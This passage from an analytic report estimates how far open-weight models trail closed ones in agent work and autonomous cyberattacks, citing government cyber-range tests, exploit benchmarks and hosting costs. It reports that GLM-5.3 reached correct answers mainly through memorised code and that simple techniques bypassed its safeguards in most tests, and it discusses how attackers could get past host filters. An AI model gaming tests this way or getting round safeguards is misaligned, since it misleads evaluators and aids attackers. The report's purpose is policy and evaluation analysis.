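| Net improvement | +0.9% | +5.1% |
| Command-line reliability | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Praise versus complaint | +1.3% | +7.7% |
| Confirmed success | +3.8% | +3.9% |

The new model had become far better at the command line, which agrees with its Terminal-Bench result, and users were happier with it. But despite a fivefold increase on a benchmark, users confirmed that it had finished their task hardly more often than they had with K3. Three other open-weight models had higher rates of confirmed completion.

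The gap to the best closed models was large. A later Arena chart, *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, shows Opus 5.5 at +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra at +15.15%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash at +5.13%, about the same as K3.1 Pro's earlier score. So the model that nearly tied with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, and beat Astra, appears to be well behind both in ordinary use. The comparison with K3.1 Pro is rough because Arena changed its method on 18 November and the scores depend on which other models are in the pool.

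Thirteenth place also sounds worse than it is, because Arena lists some models several times with different settings. Backlist's *@arena* (2026) reproduces a June post in which Arena ranked GLM-5.2 tenth, close to Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning turned off. The drop from tenth to thirteenth is not evidence that open-weight models were losing ground.

Arena's sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and in one week fewer than 3% of them had what Arena counts as very long chains of calls. METR's tasks are longer, with a fixed goal and an automatic check. In Arena's sessions, the instructions are vague, the user changes course halfway and only the user can say whether the result is right. The difference in K3.1 Pro's results therefore suggests trouble with vague or changing requests more than trouble with task length. METR has found that agents in general do worse on messier tasks, and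 also when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check.

### Learning from agent use

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers learn from how people use their agents, which could explain why closed models might be more dependable than open ones with the same scores. People who use Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, provide real tasks, corrections and signs of whether the work was good. The developers can turn these into training tasks or train directly on the feedback. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate.

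Open-weight developers get less of this feedback, partly because they can't see the sessions of people who run their models elsewhere. Training on a closed model's answers, known as distillation, doesn't fully replace it. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from imitating a stronger model.

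Agent Arena's first table, from June 2026, fits this argument quite well. GPT-5.5 ranked first at +10.7%, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The open-weight GLM-5.1 came next at +3.4%, ahead of every Google model, while xAI's Grok 4.3 was last at −25.1%. Google and xAI also keep the weights of those Gemini and Grok models private, so closed weights alone don't make an agent dependable. The two leading companies also had the most popular coding agents. Arena compared only the models inside its agents, so their lead doesn't come from Claude Code or Codex being better scaffolds.

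But the pattern has other explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend much more on computing power than Z.ai or Moonshot, and they may be better at training agents. Open-weight developers have access to users too. Moonshot has its own coding and office agents, Kimi Code and Kimi Work, and its net improvement score on Agent Arena rose by about four points between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Test scores and usefulness can also diverge among closed models, as they did for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

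Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest to the frontier in coding, where public code is plentiful and software can check the results. The same may hold for other work with a clear test of success. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. Mythos 5, a closed model, dates from June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

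A limit on autonomy would then hold longer for some users than for others. Someone whose task has an automatic check can run an open-weight agent unattended, discard the failures and try again. An office worker who has to read through a report to check the agent's work loses time to every failure, and so has more reason to stay with a restricted closed model even after an open one has matched its scores.

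## Tests of open models in autonomous cyberattacks

In autonomous cyberattacks, the best open-weight models of 2026 performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. This ability offers the best evidence of any agent ability on how long a restraint can hold, because closed developers specifically restrict it and two government institutes, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US, have run the same tests on open and closed models. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier against agentic hacking and kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. AISI has tested cyber abilities since 2023, so it can compare a new open-weight model with closed ones from several earlier dates.

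### Short tasks and a whole attack

AISI based its July 2026 estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

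The second was the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI gives detailed results for one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models generally had ten runs each, of up to 100 million tokens per run.

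| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That estimate describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on the range, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI doesn't say how far behind V4-Pro was.

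Open models lag further behind the frontier on the range than on narrow tasks, which is unsurprising because the range is a chain of 32 steps. However, AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag on narrow tasks. CAISI had estimated that the model was about six months behind overall, so its lag was shorter in hacking.

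Older results from CAISI fit the longer lags of 2025. On CVE-Bench, a test based on publicly catalogued security flaws, DeepSeek-R1 scored 27% and Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 51%. Claude Opus 4, released more than five months before Kimi, scored 67%.

The gap had narrowed since 2025, but GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026's jump in cyber ability, which came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

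### Kimi K3 in July

In an early test of autonomous cyberattacks, Kimi K3 fell well short of the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, a few days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. They reported that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had already managed six of ten by mid-May. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

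Even a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 90% chance in 22. A closed model with a 60% success rate needs only three tries to pass 90%. Someone who has the weights can keep trying, because there is no account for a developer to close. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert a defender, and "The Last Ones" has no penalty for alerting one.

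K3 was further behind at developing exploits, which are working attacks built on a software flaw. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a known flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not reach the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best US models reached it for 20 on average.

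This is a surprisingly wide gap for a model that came second only to Claude Fable 5 on long office tasks. The technology site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain it. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little about advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers could match Claude at ordinary work without learning to write exploits.

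If the distillation account is right, blocking hacking at the API slows rival developers as well as attackers, so the block stays effective for longer. The evidence for this account is thin. GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking than overall, the opposite of what the account would predict, and Z.ai's next model improved at hacking by means other than distillation.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

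Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such training doesn't depend on a closed model's answers. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

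*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla had published security fixes for these releases but had not yet delivered the fixes to users. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that by the autumn a downloadable model could build attacks on an up-to-date browser by itself. The result can't be compared directly with K3's failures on ExploitBench, because the targets and the starting information were different.

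Epoch AI publishes a version of its capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | April | 165 |

Barry bases the title claim of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on these scores. The six to seven months run from March and April to October, when Epoch published the comparison. AISI instead measures the time between model releases, which puts GLM-5.3, released in August, about five months behind GPT-5.4. Epoch's figure therefore doesn't show that the gap had widened since AISI's July study. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

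In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) made a more alarming comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without help, which would make the lag four to five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments worry about Z.ai's models. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so a lag measured from GPT-5.4 is better supported.

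Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5, which was only two months older. That result alone could suggest that there was no lag. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a reason to be careful with such tests when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter.

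Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the company's best recorded result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Irregular doesn't give a lag in months, but its results don't suggest one much shorter than AISI's or Epoch's.

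### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

In December 2026, AISI reported results from three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released almost five months before K3.1 Pro's weights. No open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July, while the models anyone could download had become more capable.

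K3.1 Pro had therefore at least come close to matching the April jump that GLM-5.2 had missed. Moonshot even says it cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The five-month estimate of the lag may be slightly too short, because it depends on which closed model counts as the first at that level. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If the two models perform equally well on the new ranges, K3.1 Pro matched a level that Anthropic had reached by April, and the lag was about seven months. AISI correctly calls Mythos 5 the closed frontier of June 2026, but that doesn't establish when a closed model first became that capable.

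Closed models had also improved by then. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra already scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, six points above Mythos Preview and 11 above GLM-5.3. Anthropic had also replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 for its vetted users. By November, limits that covered only the hacking abilities of June 2026 were mostly ineffective, because people could download a model with comparable abilities. Limits on the abilities that were new that autumn probably still worked.

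### Chance, skill and staying power

The samples are small. One completion in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so completions alone barely distinguish K3 from the closed models. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes progress made in failed runs. But steps differ in difficulty, and one good run can move the average. Excluding its one complete run, K3 averaged about step 15.

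There are more of the narrow tasks, but only eight of the 70 are at expert level, so one task can move a model's expert score by up to 12.5 percentage points. AISI found the same four-month lag at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert-level result is the least certain. ExploitBench has a different weakness, since all the vulnerabilities it tests come from one piece of software. The institutes based K3's overall cyber score on that benchmark alone.

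It is also unclear why models stop partway through a range. A model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of its plan after hours of work. AISI says it can't tell from its results which is the cause. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. The two models were equally good at narrow tasks, which suggests that GLM-5.2 had trouble sustaining a long task. But it might equally have lacked a skill that the narrow tasks don't cover.

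K3's results don't settle the question either. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same probability q of success, and a failure ends the run. Then:

probability of completing the range = q^32

average number of steps completed = q + q² + … + q^32

With q at about 0.958, a model completes 25% of its runs and averages 17 steps, as K3 did. In a set of ten runs, such a model would finish at most one about a quarter of the time. K3's results are therefore consistent with a steady risk of losing track of the task, but a few very hard steps towards the end could produce the same average.

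How long restraints on AI agents can hold depends partly on why open-weight models trail. If they struggle to keep working through long tasks, any developer that improves its agents at ordinary long tasks will also make them better at attacking networks, even if it avoids hacking data. K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. Moonshot trained it much more on many kinds of work and says it cut the hacking data, yet the model kept up with Mythos 5 on the new ranges. If open-weight models instead lack hacking skills, developers can keep them behind for longer by leaving those skills out of training.

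### What changes outside the laboratory

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or security software, and its designers deliberately left a way through. K3's complete run shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but not that it could get into a well-run bank.

The lack of defenders affects the lag less than it affects this absolute judgement, because closed models had the same easy conditions. The lag could still be longer in practice if closed models are better at avoiding detection, which "The Last Ones" doesn't reward. AISI's December result is some evidence against a longer lag, because the new ranges had stronger security and K3.1 Pro was still level with a closed model from five months before.

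AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Anyone with the weights can keep working on the scaffold or train the model further. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. But the same number of tokens costs less with an open-weight model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more attempts than the tests allowed.

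The US models in the joint test of K3 had their safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's general evaluations. The results are therefore less informative about what an unvetted person can use on a given day.

An attacker blocked by Anthropic's classifiers can get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger Claude model, although GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier in every broad comparison. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular, which does not sell a competing model, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios.

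## The cost and hardware of running open agents

A downloadable model frees people from a developer's limits only if they can run it. The best open-weight models are now so large that most users rent access from a hosting company. Running one privately takes a set of data-centre chips that rents for roughly $800 to $1,600 a day. But the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, so cost may delay an individual by months or years and a well-funded group hardly at all.

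### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI published the best-known price estimates in 2025. For each of six benchmarks, it took the score of an older model such as GPT-4, found the cheapest models that matched it over time, and fitted a trend to their prices per token. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other benchmark scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

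The 900-fold annual rate is for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions. It comes from a line fitted to four models released within seven months, the last being Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Over that period the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, and the annual rate assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace for a full year. The 9-fold rate is for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on general knowledge and is based on 19 months of data.

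These figures are also prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that this makes the organisation's earlier series poor evidence, and suggests a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year instead. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

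*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range, calculated by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which anyone sold them. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for fixing software bugs, the test closest to agent work, was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a modest price rise to a 32-fold fall.

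Costs fall at such different rates partly because new abilities start out expensive. At first only one or two very large models have them, and then developers train smaller models to match. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Small models could already reach the low scores, so there was less room for their cost to fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, which alone would account for most of a 1.7-fold fall.

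How fast prices fall also depends on how the ability is defined. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest "GPT-4-class" model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or only about threefold a year. A small model can match GPT-4 on one exam well before it matches GPT-4 at everything else. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives even slower rates, with prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. But those rates track the prices of whatever models are in each tier, and those models keep getting better.

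A customer who can't yet afford an ability has to wait for its cost to fall far enough, like a developer with a smaller training budget. If costs fall fivefold a year, a customer who can pay half the current cost waits about five months, and one who can pay a fiftieth waits 29 months. If costs fall tenfold a year, the first customer waits under four months, which is about as long as the open-weight lag, and the second waits 20 months.

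The price of running a model of a given quality falls mainly when somebody releases a cheaper model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter and found that the price of a given quality fell by about 70% a year. Nearly all of this decline came from new models, and the list prices of existing models did not fall. Prices for open-weight models can also rise. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

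The newest abilities are also becoming more expensive to run at launch. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. API limits on a new kind of agent may therefore hold for longer after comparable weights are released than they would have two years earlier.

### What a finished task costs

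The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an agent. The scaffold sends the whole transcript with every request, so the number of input tokens grows with the square of the number of turns. If each of n turns adds m tokens, then:

total input = m × n(n + 1) / 2

With 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the agent sends about 20 million tokens, although the final transcript has only 200,000. Most API providers therefore store their work on the part of the transcript they have already processed and charge less for it. The size of this discount can determine which model is cheaper. CAISI listed new input at $1.74 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini, but stored input at $0.0145 and $0.075, respectively. At these prices, the input for the 200-turn task would cost about $0.64 with V4 Pro and $1.64 with GPT-5.4 mini.

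This helps to explain why V4 Pro cost so little to run in AISI's simulated network attacks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. But V4 Pro did worse than the other models. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far, and GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much.

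The cost gap was wider on narrow cyber tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI based all these figures on the developers' prices, even though it ran the open-weight models elsewhere. Someone who avoids DeepSeek's servers might pay considerably more than the $0.28 or the $1.19.

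CAISI's comparison favours open weights much less. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro on public tests and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. AISI had compared open-weight models with large Claude models, whereas CAISI chose a small closed model built to be cheap.

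Small closed models can also be good at agent work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and scored higher on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work, but it scored only 41% on recalling details from long texts, against 82% for GPT-5.5. Customers who only want a lower bill may therefore not need open weights, but switching to Luna won't help those who want to escape a safeguard if OpenAI applies the same safeguard to it.

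At the top of the open-weight field, the price advantage has nearly gone. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index in July:

| Model | Parameters | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Not published | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Not published | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 2.8 trillion | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 753 billion | $0.32 |
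| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 1.6 trillion | $0.04 |

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens for the same work, so the output cost about three times as much. But some open models are still much cheaper. Willison describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that cost about $0.028 per task, a tenth of the cost of models with similar scores.

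The scaffold also affects cost. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, ran K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold, OpenCode. K3 did better and cost less overall despite its higher token prices, because it used 0.56 million tokens per episode compared with Sonnet 5's 0.73 million. K3 did worse and cost more in a different scaffold that called the model for every action and kept resending old memories.

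### Buying success with more attempts

A cheap model doesn't have to be as reliable as an expensive one if its user can run it several times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula from the unilateralist's curse.

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a LessWrong post, applies this to METR's time horizons. It takes the task lengths at which leading American models succeeded 50% or 80% of the time, finds the success rates of Chinese models at those lengths, and calculates the number of attempts, n, that the Chinese models would need to match them. Two attempts were enough for every pair except Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. On tasks that o3 completes 80% of the time, for example, a second independent attempt would raise DeepSeek-R1-0528's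 success rate from 57% to 82%.

If a user retries a task until it succeeds, the expected cost is c / p, where c is the cost of one attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. At AISI's prices for narrow tasks, 44 attempts with V4 Pro cost less than one with Opus 4.5. If the price ratio held on harder tasks, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts. On this reasoning, a lag in reliability hardly matters once a model is cheap to run.

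But a reader of the post objected that attempts are unlikely to be independent. Its author went back to METR's results for individual tasks, agreed, and called the method flawed. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi almost always failed, however often METR ran it, while the leading models sometimes succeeded. An average success rate hides this. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest, much like the pattern METR found for GPT-5. Its average is 50%, but repetition helps with only a third of the tasks:

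| Attempts | Even chance on every task | Even chance on a third of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

Repeated attempts make an open-weight agent more reliable at tasks it can sometimes do, but add little at tasks it can't do. They also help users of closed models, who can rerun a stronger agent.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all the right ones but also a fifth of the wrong ones. Of the results it accepts, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68%, are right. At the same success rate, only a better checker would raise that figure, because more attempts increase the accepted right and wrong results in the same proportion.

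Having a person check an agent's output can cost far more than the tokens. At 30% success, a user reads 3.3 reports on average to find a good one. If each takes an hour to check and an hour costs $60, the user spends $200 on checking to save perhaps a dollar in fees. Rerunning the agent also doesn't help if its first attempt deleted the company's records.

None of this protects much against attackers, who can usually tell whether an exploit worked. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, which is trivial for a criminal group. A company that limits its API to keep a hacking ability from such groups therefore can't count on the cost of running open models to make the limit last much longer.

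### The memory that a large model needs

The best open-weight models keep growing, even as the price of a given ability falls. Moonshot's models from K2 to K2.6 each had a trillion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so it should need the same hardware.

K3 has a mixture-of-experts design. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that each mixture-of-experts layer contains 896 sub-networks, or experts, and uses 16 of them for any one token. Computing a token uses only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, so it takes about as much computation as running a model less than 4% of K3's size. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all the parameters readily accessible.

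The memory needed for the weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The published version of K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes (TB), according to Thunder Compute, a cloud company. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the model would take up 5.6 TB, but Moonshot published it in a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis. Storing every parameter in 4 bits would take 1.4 TB. The format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB, and the remainder is probably parts of the model stored at higher precision.

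The table gives the smallest number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) whose combined memory holds the weights.

| Precision | Weights | Nvidia H200 (141 GB each) | Nvidia B300 (288 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.6 TB | 40 | 20 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 TB | 20 | 10 |
| 4-bit, as published | 1.56 TB | 12 | 6 |

The machine also needs memory for the transcripts it is working on, and companies usually sell these GPUs in servers of eight, so in practice K3 needs two H200 servers or one B300 server. Interconnects' guess of $10,000 a day for a hundred chips is $100 a day per chip. At that rate, renting the two H200 servers would cost about $1,600 a day, and renting the B300 server about $800.

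At K3's price of $0.94 per task, a user would have to run between 850 and 1,700 tasks a day before a private machine became cheaper than the API. A lone user pays for the whole machine and leaves most of it idle, but a hosting company can reach that volume easily. Much of the time spent producing a token goes into reading weights from memory, and a host can read them once for many customers' requests.

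Slower machines can also run K3. A workstation with 2 TB of ordinary memory could hold the weights, but it would have to read about 55 GB of them for each token. If its memory delivers 500 GB a second, it can write at most nine tokens a second, or 100,000 in about three hours. It would also be very slow at processing the long transcripts that agents send. These delays would frustrate a programmer, but someone who wanted to hide what they were doing might accept them.

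Smaller models need much less hardware. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up 753 GB and fits on one H200 server. Mozilla estimates that in September 2026 the best open-weight model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best one that could run on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

### Graphics cards and laptops

A model that runs on a computer people already own needs no hosting company. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the frontier was ahead of models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. They set the limit for that card at about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size uses 20 of the card's 32 GB and leaves the rest for the transcript.

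Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the study, lists a lag of six months on Artificial Analysis' index, seven months on two sets of exam questions and twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The longer lag on LMArena, the only one of the four tests that human users judge, is consistent with this warning.

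Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) goes too far for agents when it concludes that any frontier ability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The study mostly measured answers to single questions, and Epoch AI later wrote that a model below some size is probably too small for strong general agentic ability, no matter which larger model it learns from. Heavily distilled models also tend to be more brittle, which matters more in a 200-step task than in a single answer.

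Pateder's June 2026 essay, *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, gives a much longer estimate. Pateder starts from an open-weight lag of about four months and projects when models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop will match various closed models on benchmarks. The forecast covers machines with different amounts of memory, which cost from $1,000 to $5,000 in June. Pateder expects the small models to match the closed ones in real use roughly 6 to 12 months after they match them on benchmarks.

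Pateder calls the forecast conservative because it assumes that laptops won't improve. That is true only if memory doesn't become more expensive. If it does, the same budget would buy a laptop with less memory, and the forecast date would be later.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, already performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. Getting the same performance from a 40-billion-parameter model would require a 70-fold reduction in size, or about six halvings. To do this by the end of 2029, developers would have to halve the size needed roughly every six months.

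Small models have done better than that on a single exam. In Epoch AI's price data, Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 53% on graduate-level science questions in December 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier and 29 times the size, scored 50%. But a single exam can overstate a small model's ability. For long agent tasks, 2029 seems possible rather than likely, and a limit that depends on people not having a suitable computer could hold for two or three years.

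### Hosting companies as a second chokepoint

Until then, nearly everyone who uses a very large open-weight model will do so on somebody else's servers. Thunder Compute calls a hosted API the only option for most teams that want K3, though it has an interest in selling computing power. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models and 23% named difficult deployment. Hosted use is also large. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, and Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August were open-weight.

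Each of those requests passes through a hosting company, which has the same technical controls over K3 that Anthropic has over Claude. The host could also restore safeguards that the weights lack.

Only Anthropic can decide who uses Claude's weights, but any company with two suitable servers can offer K3. If 20 hosts each have an independent 10% chance of leaving out a filter, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Changing hosts is hardly more work for a customer than changing models, so a strict host mostly sends its worst customers to a lax one. Some customers also choose a host because it promises to delete their data, and a host that does this can't look for attacks spread over weeks of innocent-looking requests.

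The developer of an open-weight model could influence hosts through the model's licence. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* reports that the licence for K3's weights includes thresholds and is more restrictive than the licences for most of the code Moonshot released alongside them. Moonshot could in principle require large hosts to install safeguards as a condition of use. This would work on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would have little effect on a small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue.

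Users can also bypass the hosts without buying hardware by renting GPUs from a cloud provider and loading the weights themselves, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. A company that rents out bare machines can find out who is paying, but it doesn't normally see what the model is doing. Moonshot also tested K3 on chips from makers other than Nvidia, according to Yicai Global, so controlling one supplier's chips would not stop users from running models this way.

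Hosts can therefore limit what ordinary customers do with open agents, but they have little power over determined attackers. If the main hosts all required human approval for certain actions, most small businesses would probably accept it rather than rent two servers. The requirement could prevent many accidents even after the weights are public, and it could stop a teenager who wants to try out a hacking agent but has no credit card to rent GPUs. A criminal group that can spend $1,600 a day needs only a cloud account in a false name to avoid the requirement, and a government can buy the servers.

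## What happened when developers restricted access

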